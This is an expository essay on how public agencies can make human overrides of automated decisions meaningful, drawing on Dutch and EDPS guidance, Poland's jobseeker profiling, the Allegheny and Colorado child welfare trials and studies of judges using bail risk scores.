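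An agency may not know whether its human checks on automated systems are meaningful. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked the national tax administration, the Belastingdienst, about the software it uses to select cases for extra attention. *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025 (2025-007107)* (2025), the appendices to a letter, contains the authority's findings. The Belastingdienst had more than 100 such tools in use and reported human intervention for more than three quarters of them. The authority replied that the Belastingdienst still had to assess whether that intervention was meaningful. In its response, the Belastingdienst listed as one of the authority's three serious concerns that meaningful intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to show that it did.

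The Dutch authority fined Uber almost 825 million euros over automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the authority held that a human review must be able to change the outcome. Uber has appealed.

### The person and the action

An override can fail because of the person or because of the actions available to them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls these two factors oversight capability and intervention feasibility. Capability covers the overseer's permission to act, skill, willingness, understanding of the situation and coordination with anyone who shares the task. Feasibility depends on whether an available action would deal with the risk, given the effort and cost involved, how often it is needed, how urgent the case is and what the agency's policies allow.

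An officer may know that the payroll figure includes back pay, have permission to correct it and want to do so. But only a technical unit can change the record, which takes six weeks, and the claimant's rent is due on 1 June. The officer is capable, but the intervention is not feasible. In another office, a colleague could cancel the proposal in ten seconds, but nobody has told him that the scheme ignores back pay. He needs training, whereas the first officer needs a faster correction process. A manager who sees only that both benefits stopped could easily choose the wrong remedy.

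Both officers also have to notice that something is wrong. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a separate process, monitoring. It requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. If an employer's letter is in the wrong archive, it is not available to the officer, and if it is on page nine of a scanned bundle, she may miss it.

The framework came from a 2025 seminar of researchers in fields including computer science, psychology and law. They applied their template for documenting oversight to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it clarified who was responsible for what. They did not measure whether using it reduced errors, and none of the four cases involved a benefits office. The distinction is still useful for finding out why an agency's overrides fail.

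### Six conditions for a usable override

The most practical guidance comes from two regulators. In May 2026 the EDPS issued its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, though the EDPS does not present it as a formal test of compliance. The Dutch data protection authority published final guidance in July 2025 after consulting on a draft. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the final version, which calls for manageable workloads, training, clear interfaces and real authority to override. The consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), lists many questions an agency can ask itself. Both regulators draw largely on existing research and professional experience, so their advice is well informed, but an agency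 should still check whether it works in its own offices.

One item on the EDPS checklist is whether the task description explicitly allows the operator to override the system. A benefits agency should check that the officer's job description, his software permissions and his manager's instructions all agree. If the job description allows him to correct a figure but his account can only read it, he cannot correct it. Authority is also missing where officers ask a team leader before every override, or where a group reviews a system it cannot change. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

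An officer who has only the data the software used can do little more than repeat its calculation. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the examples of a misplaced comma that makes an amount look fraudulent and an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. It advises agencies to let assessors add relevant information and, where necessary, contact the person concerned. It also warns that contacting people can burden them, so officers need to know when to do it.

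The officer in the rent benefit case needs the employer's letter in the same file as the proposal. He also needs a short explanation of the system's reasoning, stating that the limit is 1,600 euros and that the system used a figure of 2,100, the payroll total for May including any one-off payments. The mention of one-off payments would probably be enough to reveal the error. The EDPS also recommends displaying confidence scores, which estimate how likely a result is to be correct. These can help with a fraud score produced by machine learning, but they would not have helped the woman, because the system was correct that 2,100 is more than 1,600 and the error was in the figure it used.

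A system's recommendations are harder to explain when it has learned its rules from data. For high-stakes decisions, many researchers recommend models that people can read, such as decision trees, and the European Data Protection Supervisor sees clear advantages in them. Some tools generate explanations for models that are too complex to read, but a clear explanation can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. When officers have no usable reasons for a recommendation, they tell claimants that "the computer refused it", and the reasons on file only restate the result.

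The EDPS asks whether operators have a maximum workload for each shift, meaning a limit on files rather than on overrides, and whether they do other tasks while overseeing the system. To give officers enough time, an agency should first measure how long a proper check takes, including finding letters and making telephone calls, and then work out how many staff it needs. The rent benefit agency had 800 referred files a month at half an hour each, enough work for about three officers. If one leaves and the agency doesn't replace her, the other two have about 267 hours for the same files, or 20 minutes each. They will still have the right to override, but they will skip the telephone call.

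The design of the task can also make overriding slower than agreeing. If an officer needs ten extra minutes to write a reason each time he overrides the proposal, six overrides take an extra hour, which makes it harder to meet a target for closed files. An agency can reduce the difference by asking for a short reason whether he agrees or overrides, whenever a benefit would end. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens similarly wants training to ensure that assessors can justify accepting a result as well as rejecting it. Officers probably have too little time if they approve proposals faster than anyone could read the documents, or if overrides fall sharply at the end of the month.

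The EDPS recommends showing operators examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which people exposed to failures during training showed less automation bias. For the rent benefit, officers could work through twenty closed files, five of which contain a wrong proposal, including one caused by back pay. They would explain their decisions and then learn which proposals were wrong. They also need to practise the override itself, because someone who has never opened the correction form is unlikely to try it for the first time when busy. The agency should review the training when it updates the software, since a change in the system's logic can make earlier lessons obsolete.

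The Dutch authority's draft includes a useful question: could the assessors make the decision without the algorithm? If not, they have no independent basis for disagreeing with it. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, they reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its output, were unsure how to use the scores, and sometimes followed them uncritically.

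Workers need an override that they can find and know how to use. The EDPS asks whether operators can easily reach the override command, and whether the organisation has tested the interface with representative users. The Dutch draft describes a manager who sees at once that a performance warning concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to change anything in the system. An interface can also push people towards a result before they have considered it. For example, a red risk score can suggest fraud when it indicates only a reason to look further. Agencies should therefore use neutral colours and think about what officers see first, since people tend to hold on to the first information they receive. For the rent benefit, the screen could show the employer's letter before the proposal.

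The control must also let the officer correct the wrong figure. If he can only accept or reject the proposal, he can save the woman's benefit this month, but the program will use the same figure if it checks May's earnings again. A separate field for regular earnings would let him enter 1,200 euros without changing the payroll total of 2,100, so he would have no reason to falsify the record. The correction must then reach the payment system in time. An override saved on 30 May is too late if the agency sent its payment instructions to the bank on 28 May, unless somebody can issue a separate payment. Agencies can test this by running a dummy case from the officer's screen to the bank instruction. Where the control doesn't work, officers keep private spreadsheets, email colleagues in other departments, or advise claimants to file an objection because it will be quicker.

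The EDPS argues that operators can use their power to override only if they do not fear open or hidden consequences for doing so. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens agrees that assessors should not be punished for a mistake, but adds that incorrect decisions can still have consequences and that the organisation must be able to judge the quality of an assessor's work. An agency could state in writing that an honest override with a reason will lead at most to a correction, feedback or more training, even if it turns out to be wrong. Falsifying a figure or concealing an override would remain a disciplinary matter.

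The rule must also cover informal consequences. A manager can discourage overrides without formally punishing anyone, by reading out each officer's override count at a team meeting or giving the most independent officer the worst shifts. Reviewing overrides but never acceptances also discourages overrides, because accepting becomes the safer choice for the officer. The rules in the rent benefit table avoid this by having a colleague review every decision to end a benefit, including those where the officer followed the software's advice.

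Recording overrides creates a dilemma. The EDPS checklist calls for organisations to record and analyse all of them, and agile accountability is impossible without a recorded reason. But the Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question an algorithm openly.

### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. The category affected how much support a person received. Client advisors, the counsellors who dealt with jobseekers, were the system's designated human supervisors. They had the authority to override a person's category and could correct the data.

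Advisors in Polish employment offices rarely corrected the profiles that an algorithm assigned to unemployed people. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), by the sociologists Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zielenska, examines how advisors oversaw the algorithm. The staff handbook said that the system recorded every change, including corrections to data. One advisor from the pilot study recalled that a trainer, who had helped design the profiling tool, warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and they would "have to explain themselves". The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, draws on the paper and attributes the small number of corrections partly to this kind of information. It says that advisors feared punishment for errors.

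The EDPS also reports that advisors had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when or how to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. It adds that the system presented its results in a way that made it hard to judge whether they were accurate or suited the person. Although advisors had the formal authority to override, nearly every condition for using it was weak or missing.

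A low override rate does not prove that staff lack a real power to override, because they might agree with a system that is usually right. In Poland, accounts from inside the offices make agreement a much less convincing explanation. It is harder to say how much each obstacle mattered, because the trainer's warning comes from one advisor's recollection and the study does not separate the effect of fear from that of workload. Removing the threat without reducing advisors' caseloads might have changed little.

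The trainer's warning is also a problem for agile accountability, which requires workers to explain why they depart from the system's result. Bovens' definition of accountability includes having to explain oneself, but staff in Poland took this requirement as a reason to keep quiet. Having to explain a decision to a distant ministry looks like an interrogation when no purpose is stated and people who accept the result don't have to explain anything. Advisors might have responded differently if a colleague had read their reasons within two weeks, if acceptances had needed reasons too, and if the office had shown them a category rule it had changed because of their corrections. The Polish case makes this plausible, but Poland never tried it.

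The scheme ended in 2019, a year after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to determine which data the employment offices could use for profiling. The ruling left open whether an advisor could really depart from a category. Since advisors had recorded so few disagreements, the ministry had little information from its own staff about where the algorithm went wrong.

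### Responsibility should not exceed power

A worker whose right to override exists only on paper can still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, the person closest to the controls absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish developed the idea partly from aviation, including the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The pilots had to take over when the automated systems failed, and the EDPS attributes their inability to respond partly to insufficient training and reliance on automation. It also quotes Elish's observation that people perform badly when they must "jump into an emergency situation at the last minute".

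An operator can still be at fault. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. American accident investigators found that her distraction prevented her from acting in time, and that Uber had not done enough to keep its safety drivers attentive. She was responsible for failing to oversee the car, and the company was responsible for relying on one person's unbroken attention with so little to support it. An inquiry that looked only at the driver would have left the same weakness in place for the next driver.

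A more ordinary danger in the rent benefit office is that an officer with 20 minutes for a file confirms the proposal, the woman falls into arrears, and the log shows his name beside the decision. The office can truthfully say that a human made the decision and had the power to decide otherwise. Gaube and colleagues describe this fault as oversight that gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

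A person's responsibility should therefore not exceed their power. After a failure, an agency can apply this rule by asking which condition was missing and who could have supplied it. The officer remains responsible for whatever he could still have done.

| What the officer lacked | Who could have supplied it | What the officer still answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to cancel the proposal | Head of claims | Telling someone with permission that it looked wrong |
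| The employer's letter, which was in another archive | Manager responsible for the case files | Asking about a sudden rise in earnings, if he noticed it |
| Time to check the file | Manager who set the workload | Reporting that he could not check files properly |
| Knowledge that back pay does not count | Legal policy unit and training staff | Looking up the rule if he had doubts |
| A control that reached the payment system | Technical department | Reporting a correction that failed |
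| Protection from penalty | Director | Not falsifying a figure to avoid the problem |

Careless officers could use this as an excuse, since almost anyone in a public office can claim to have been short of time, but the third column limits that excuse. An officer who had 20 minutes and used two cannot blame the workload, and one who knew that his corrections were failing should have reported it. The agency can check such claims against its records of workload, training and system faults. However, the officer's duty to report depends on the protection in the last row. If managers punished the last person who complained about the workload, they are partly responsible for the officer's silence.

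Sharing responsibility more widely can also mean that nobody acts on it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. The second column therefore lists roles rather than "the organisation". The woman can still bring her claim against the agency as a whole, without having to work out which row applies.

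An agency could also satisfy the rule easily by reducing the officer's responsibility to match his lack of power. It could announce that officers process the software's results and answer only for typing errors. That would be fairer to the officer, but the woman would lose the person who was supposed to notice the employer's letter. The agency would also have to treat the decision as automated, with the legal duties that follow. Where a claimant depends on a human check, the agency has to give the officer more power instead.

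Even a well-equipped officer can't compensate for a bad system indefinitely. The EDPS considers a system's design deficient if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, and says that an organisation should not put such a system into operation until it has dealt with the risks. An officer who has to correct every third proposal has a real power to override, but he spends his day on errors that the agency should have fixed in the software.

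## How well workers override automated advice

Officers can override the software when their agency gives them time, information and a working correction form, but their overrides may still make decisions worse. The officer who keeps the woman's benefit running because of her employer's letter might ignore a correct warning in the next file because that claimant sounded honest on the telephone. Most of the evidence on how workers use overrides comes from American child protection hotlines and courts, where researchers can compare decisions with what happened later.

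*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than an unaided person, and whether people decide better with its advice. A tool can predict better than judges and still have no effect if they ignore it. An agency that wants to widen override authority has a narrower question, which is whether workers did better than the system would have in the cases where they overrode it. This is hard to answer because it requires estimating what would have happened if the workers had followed the system.

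### Allegheny County's screening tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline take reports of possible abuse or neglect and either screen them in, which sends a social worker to the family, or screen them out. The county holds hundreds of data items on the people involved, such as earlier welfare contacts and criminal records, which workers struggle to use systematically. The tool condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20.

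*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool scores a report. Two statistical models, trained on reports from April 2010 to July 2014, estimate the probability that the authorities will remove a child from home and the probability that someone will report the child again. The tool places each probability in one of twenty numbered bands and shows the worker the highest number across both models and all the children in the report, so one child's history can set the score for their siblings.

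Workers can override most scores on their own. But if any child's score for removal from home is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out. The law requires an investigation of some allegations, including sexual abuse, whatever the score.

The county investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it investigates as many as its resources allow. With the tool, however, workers investigated more of the families with very high scores and fewer of those with low or moderate ones. Among reports whose removal score should have triggered the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. Workers were therefore using the tool, but they did not always follow it, and they screened out about a third of the reports displayed with the mandatory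 label.

### Overriding a wrong score

For a time, the live database queries returned zeros where the records held other values, so some of the scores workers saw were too low or too high. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score each worker had seen with the score the model should have produced. Their data on decisions before and after the launch covered 11,802 reports in which the workers had a real choice.

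Workers did not simply follow the score on the screen. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. After visiting the families, the agency opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores and 15 per cent of the others, so the workers were evidently responding to real differences between the reports. When the correct removal score was 18 or higher, they were just as likely to investigate even if the screen showed a score more than 12 points too low.

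Call workers were less good at discounting scores that were too high. The difference was clear only in the top band, where they still investigated 57 per cent of the families that the screen wrongly labelled mandatory, against 66 per cent of all families with that label. Some of the wrongly labelled families may have had a correct score just below the threshold, however. Workers likely had trouble discounting high scores because they fear missing an abused child more than ordering an unnecessary visit. In a benefits office, where an auditor may ask about overpayments, the same caution could lead officers to accept a wrong proposal to stop paying.

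The comparison is limited because its standard, the corrected score, is itself only a prediction, and because many of the errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues were studying past records, so they could not vary the working conditions to see which ones helped. They suggest it mattered that workers could still open the underlying records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. Call workers who have only ever worked with a score might do worse.

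The overrides did not fix the software either, and De-Arteaga and colleagues do not credit them with exposing the fault. A worker who investigated a family with a displayed score of 6 had no reason to think that a database query had failed, because even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to one family. Somebody would have had to compare the reasons for many overrides to see that workers kept finding histories the score had missed.

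### Racial disparities with and without workers' judgement

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and their colleagues used Allegheny data from 2016 to 2018 to estimate what would have happened if the county had followed the score automatically, and published their results in 2022. That April, county staff told them that the dataset contained faulty identifiers for some children and recommended different data and exclusions. The researchers repeated the whole analysis with 35,697 children instead of 51,750 and compared the old and new figures in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

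With the corrected data, the tool alone would have sent investigators to 67.9 per cent of the Black children and 50.0 per cent of the white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of 7.1 points. The first analysis produced similar gaps of 20 and 9 points, so this result does not depend on how the researchers prepared the data.

The result depends on defining "the tool alone" as a hypothetical rule under which every child in the high-risk category is investigated. That category includes 58 per cent of all the children, more than the workers investigated, and Allegheny never proposed such a rule. Before the county introduced the tool, workers investigated 50.5 per cent of Black children and 42.7 per cent of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. Their judgement therefore kept the score from widening the racial gap, but left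 the gap about as wide as it was before the tool.

The accuracy comparison was much less stable. In the first analysis, the tool's decisions were accurate for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers' for 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They also doubt that later removals are a good measure of accuracy, because an investigation affects whether the authorities later remove a child, and the workers disagreed with the tool about which outcomes matter. Later removals are a poor test of workers' decisions if their task is to decide whether a child needs help now.

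### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, child protection teams of about five people met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For one randomly chosen group of families, but not the other, teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would remove a child within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency. Teams were free to ignore it, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

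Grimon and Mills measured results with hospital records, which the agency had no part in creating. They combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment in research, such as those for injuries and avoidable emergencies, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score. Admissions involving injuries fell by 21 per cent, from an average of 0.17 per child. The index result only just meets the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.046), and the injury result narrowly misses it (p = 0.068). Hospital visits are also only an indirect measure of abuse and neglect.

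The teams got these results by choosing different families to investigate, not by following the score. They investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without it, and they were hardly more likely to investigate a family with a high score than one with a low score. With the score available, investigators found an injury on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent without it. The teams' notes also referred more often to custody, siblings and recent changes. Almost all of the improvement came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the score summed up the family's history and left the team more time to consider the new allegation, but they can't rule out that seeing any score, whatever its value, reminded teams to think about that history.

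The trial could not directly test whether teams would have done even better by obeying the score. It had no group in which the score alone decided, because the law requires investigations that a score based on history would miss. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the score. Under realistic assumptions, teams using the score freely still did slightly better, though the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Among children with the maximum score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average without the tool and only 0.1 above with it. Forcing teams to investigate every child with that score would therefore have added visits for little further benefit.

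The trial also suggested that the score reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children with low scores, but only 170 of the children were Black. Some of the groups compared had fewer than 30 children, so this finding needs confirmation elsewhere.

### Following advice too readily, or only when it suits

Researchers usually divide automation bias into errors of omission, where the worker misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where the worker acts on a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence. Workers in Allegheny would have made both kinds of error if they had followed the faulty scores blindly. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to ignore even good advice after they have seen the system make a mistake.

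De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnostic work, such as monitoring a cockpit, where there is a fact to check. Algorithm aversion has appeared mostly in forecasting, where nobody can yet know the right answer. The rent benefit case is closer to diagnosis, since the employer's letter settles what the woman regularly earns. Earlier experiments also link over-reliance to time pressure and complex tasks, and suggest that people rely less blindly on a system when they have to account for their decisions to others. This supports reviewing workers' reasons, as long as the review does not frighten them as it did in Poland's employment offices.

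The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three survey experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. They gave participants the same prediction, presented as either an algorithm's or a human expert's. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result and also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. Participants showed this tendency, with no significant difference between advice from the algorithm and advice from the expert.

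The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no sign of automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had shown officials the harm a discriminatory system could do, and they suggest that this made participants more careful. If so, the effect might fade. Survey participants also know that no real person will lose anything through their answers, so the experiments are better evidence of how people respond to advice in principle than of how they treat it at the end of a long day.

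Selective adherence also appears in real decisions. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to risk scores, after Kentucky introduced a score to help reform bail, judges rejected recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities grew, and the number of people released did not increase overall. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, but they also gave young defendants shorter sentences than they would have if they had followed the tool. An agency that counted only total overrides in Virginia would have missed both patterns.

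### What judges do with risk scores

The most direct test of automated advice to a judge took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, was the first report on what its researchers believed to be the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether an arrested person can go free on a signed promise to return to court or must deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine factors, including age and criminal history, to estimate the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a recommendation. The judge received the recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random.

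*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 24 per cent when the judge had. Most of these departures were more lenient than the recommendation. After seeing the recommendation, the judge released the person without cash bail in 48 per cent of cases where the tool recommended it, but imposed cash bail in only 11 per cent of cases where the tool recommended release.

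The recommendations did not significantly change the judge's rate of wrong decisions. The tool on its own would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mostly because it would have demanded bail from more people who posed no problem. Overriding the tool was therefore sensible on the whole. Grimon and Mills point out, though, that the trial involved only one judge, and another might have overridden the same tool badly.

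The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 judges in a paper published in 2025. In its 2023 working-paper version, they reported that about 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the economists then looked for the reason in case reports, which contained details that the algorithm did not use. The better judges relied on relevant details and were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial.

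### Why the results differ

Workers can improve on a system when they know something relevant that it does not. Allegheny's call workers could hear the caller and check the records that the faulty queries had misread. Colorado's teams knew the current allegation, which the score left out by design. Grimon and Mills suspect that this omission helped, because workers knew exactly what they could add. The letter from the woman's employer gives the benefit officer the same kind of advantage. An officer who overrides because of a claimant's manner on the telephone also has extra information, but it is more like the out-of-state address.

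The quality of the advice also matters, since departing from poor advice does little harm. Most risk tools in American courts, including the Public Safety Assessment, use simple points systems or old statistical methods. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, compared judges with a more advanced machine-learning model. In their simulation, following the model could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent. Judges released many high-risk people whose current charge was minor. Even a model that imitated the judges' own past decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that some of their errors came from inconsistency. No court tested whether judges given the machine-learning model's advice would have achieved the simulated gains.

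Feedback may explain some of the remaining differences. In one laboratory experiment, ordinary people who were told after each prediction whether it was right predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial risk tool. In similar experiments without immediate feedback, people did considerably worse. A bail judge never learns whether someone kept in jail would have returned to court, but a call worker can learn what an investigator found if the agency tells her. The laboratory results do not prove that feedback would improve professional judgement, but they are a good reason to tell workers what happened after they departed from a system's advice.

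Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count errors. They can see when a judge releases someone who then misses court, but not when a judge jails someone who would have returned. Because of this gap, called the selective labels problem, a study that evaluates overrides only by observed outcomes will miss almost all unnecessary jailings. Researchers can reduce the problem where courts randomly assign cases to strict and lenient judges, because the lenient judges release some of the people whom a strict judge would have jailed.

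Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial offers a neater solution. Suppose a court randomly divides 2,000 arrested people into two groups of 1,000, and the judge sees the tool's advice for only one group. The judge releases 700 people from each. Without advice, 140 of those released miss their court date and 560 return to court. With advice, 120 miss it and 580 return. Let N be the number of people in each group who would return if released. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups.

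- Without advice, the judge wrongly releases 140 people and wrongly jails N − 560, so there are N − 420 errors.
- With advice, the judge wrongly releases 120 people and wrongly jails N − 580, so there are N − 460 errors.

In the example, the advice prevents 40 errors whatever N is, although the court still can't tell how many errors the judge made in total. The example treats a wrongful release and a wrongful detention as equally bad, and a court or agency may reasonably disagree. In Dane County, the difference in errors with and without the advice was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

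Similarly, a benefits agency usually finds out that an officer has wrongly ended a benefit only if the claimant objects, so its figures leave out the people least able to write an objection. Counting overrides does not solve this. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) found that caseworkers in St. Louis's homelessness services shifted their overrides towards whichever service had places free, so a change in the count does not necessarily mean that their judgement had changed.

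### Advice from language models

All the field studies above concern numerical scores, most of them from systems designed before 2020. Agencies are now also interested in large language models, which can read case notes and write summaries. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was keeping some families involved for too long. They tested whether Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, could find evidence in the agency's case notes of progress towards the goals in each family's service plan, and compared its results with labels they had added by hand.

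The model could help caseworkers notice progress or gaps in their work, but it missed developments that took social work training to recognise, which is where caseworkers would most want help. Moon and colleagues tested only how well the model read the notes, so their results don't show whether caseworkers would catch its mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues found in their 2024 analysis of the Dane County cases that replacing the judge with a language model would have led to more wrong decisions. Newer models may do better at both tasks.

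A written summary is also harder to override than a score. Allegheny's workers could see a score of 6 and still open the family's records, but a busy officer may read a summary instead of the records. If a model summarised the woman's file as "earnings rose to 2,100 euros in May", the sentence would be accurate but would leave out the back pay. De-Arteaga and colleagues were likewise concerned that explanations attached to scores might have discouraged Allegheny's workers from checking the original data.

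### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that governments expect far too much of the people who check automated decisions. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. In effect, these policies let an agency use an algorithm as long as a person can review or reject each result.

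Green makes two objections. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. Second, because the policies assume that they can, a human reviewer makes a faulty or unjust system look safe, which Green calls a false sense of security. The agency and the company that sold the system can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

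He does not want governments to remove the human reviewers or to ban algorithms. He proposes institutional oversight, which puts the burden of proof on the agency before it uses a system:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for this decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency must also show evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions.
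2. The agency publishes this justification, and the public must have a chance to review it. The agency may not use the algorithm until it has received democratic approval.

The studies of judges mostly support Green's first objection. If nine out of ten judges make worse decisions when they override an algorithm, a law that only requires a judge to make the final decision protects few defendants. Kentucky judges used that discretion in ways that widened racial disparities. Dane County's judge overrode a harsh tool sensibly, but the tool did not improve the judge's decisions, so it would be unlikely to pass the first stage of Green's test.

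The child protection studies are evidence against the general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Allegheny's workers caught many scores that were too low, and Colorado's teams did better with a score they were free to ignore. Both groups had access to the underlying information and a real choice about whether to follow the score, and Colorado's workers also discussed each case with colleagues. These mixed results support Green's demand for evidence more than his pessimism. An agency has to find out whether its own officers are more like Colorado's teams or the weaker judges.

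His second objection holds even where workers override well. Allegheny's workers compensated for a fault in the county's software that they had not caused and could not see. Their skill protected families, but by reducing the harm the tool did, it could also have reassured managers that the tool was sound. An agency that relies on its officers in this way is still responsible for the software.

The best evidence for human oversight came from a trial in which the Colorado agency was already using the score for real families. A strict reading of the first stage of Green's institutional oversight proposal would have forbidden that trial, because the evidence it was meant to produce did not yet exist. Agencies could avoid this problem by seeking public approval for a limited trial, with a date on which the system stops unless the results justify keeping it. Small agencies would find this harder,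 since few handle enough cases to detect an effect as modest as Colorado's. They could at least test their officers on closed files that contain known errors, though good results would not guarantee good decisions under pressure.

Approval before use also cannot catch a fault that appears later. Allegheny's models could have passed a careful public review because the error was in the live queries that supplied their data. To find it, the county needed someone to notice that workers kept overriding low scores and to ask them what they had seen in the records.

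## Setting limits on overrides

An agency rarely knows beforehand whether its workers' overrides will improve decisions or make them worse, but it can reduce the risk of worse decisions by limiting the power to override. In *5 design hacks for AI-enabled public services*, the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which works with the city's councils, uses a fictional case to show the harm a badly chosen limit can do.

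A council's safeguarding software raises a family's case to urgent because of keywords in a social worker's notes, triggering a mandatory investigation. The social worker can see that the software has misread routine follow-up comments as signs of danger, but only a manager can lower the alert, and hers is in meetings all afternoon. The investigation team calls the family, who find the call distressing and do not fully understand what it is about.

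The council in this story requires a second signature, and it could have chosen other limits.

| Limit | What the social worker can do that afternoon | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free override with a reason | Lower the alert at once and write down why | If she is wrong, nobody stops her in time |
| Second signature | Ask someone else to lower it, and wait | Delay, and the signer's time |
| Cap on overrides | Lower it, if she has an override left | Families flagged after she has used them up get no correction |
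| Different rules for overrides that help and that harm | It depends on whether the council thinks lowering an alert helps the family or endangers a child | The council must decide whose harm counts |

### Reasons and signatures

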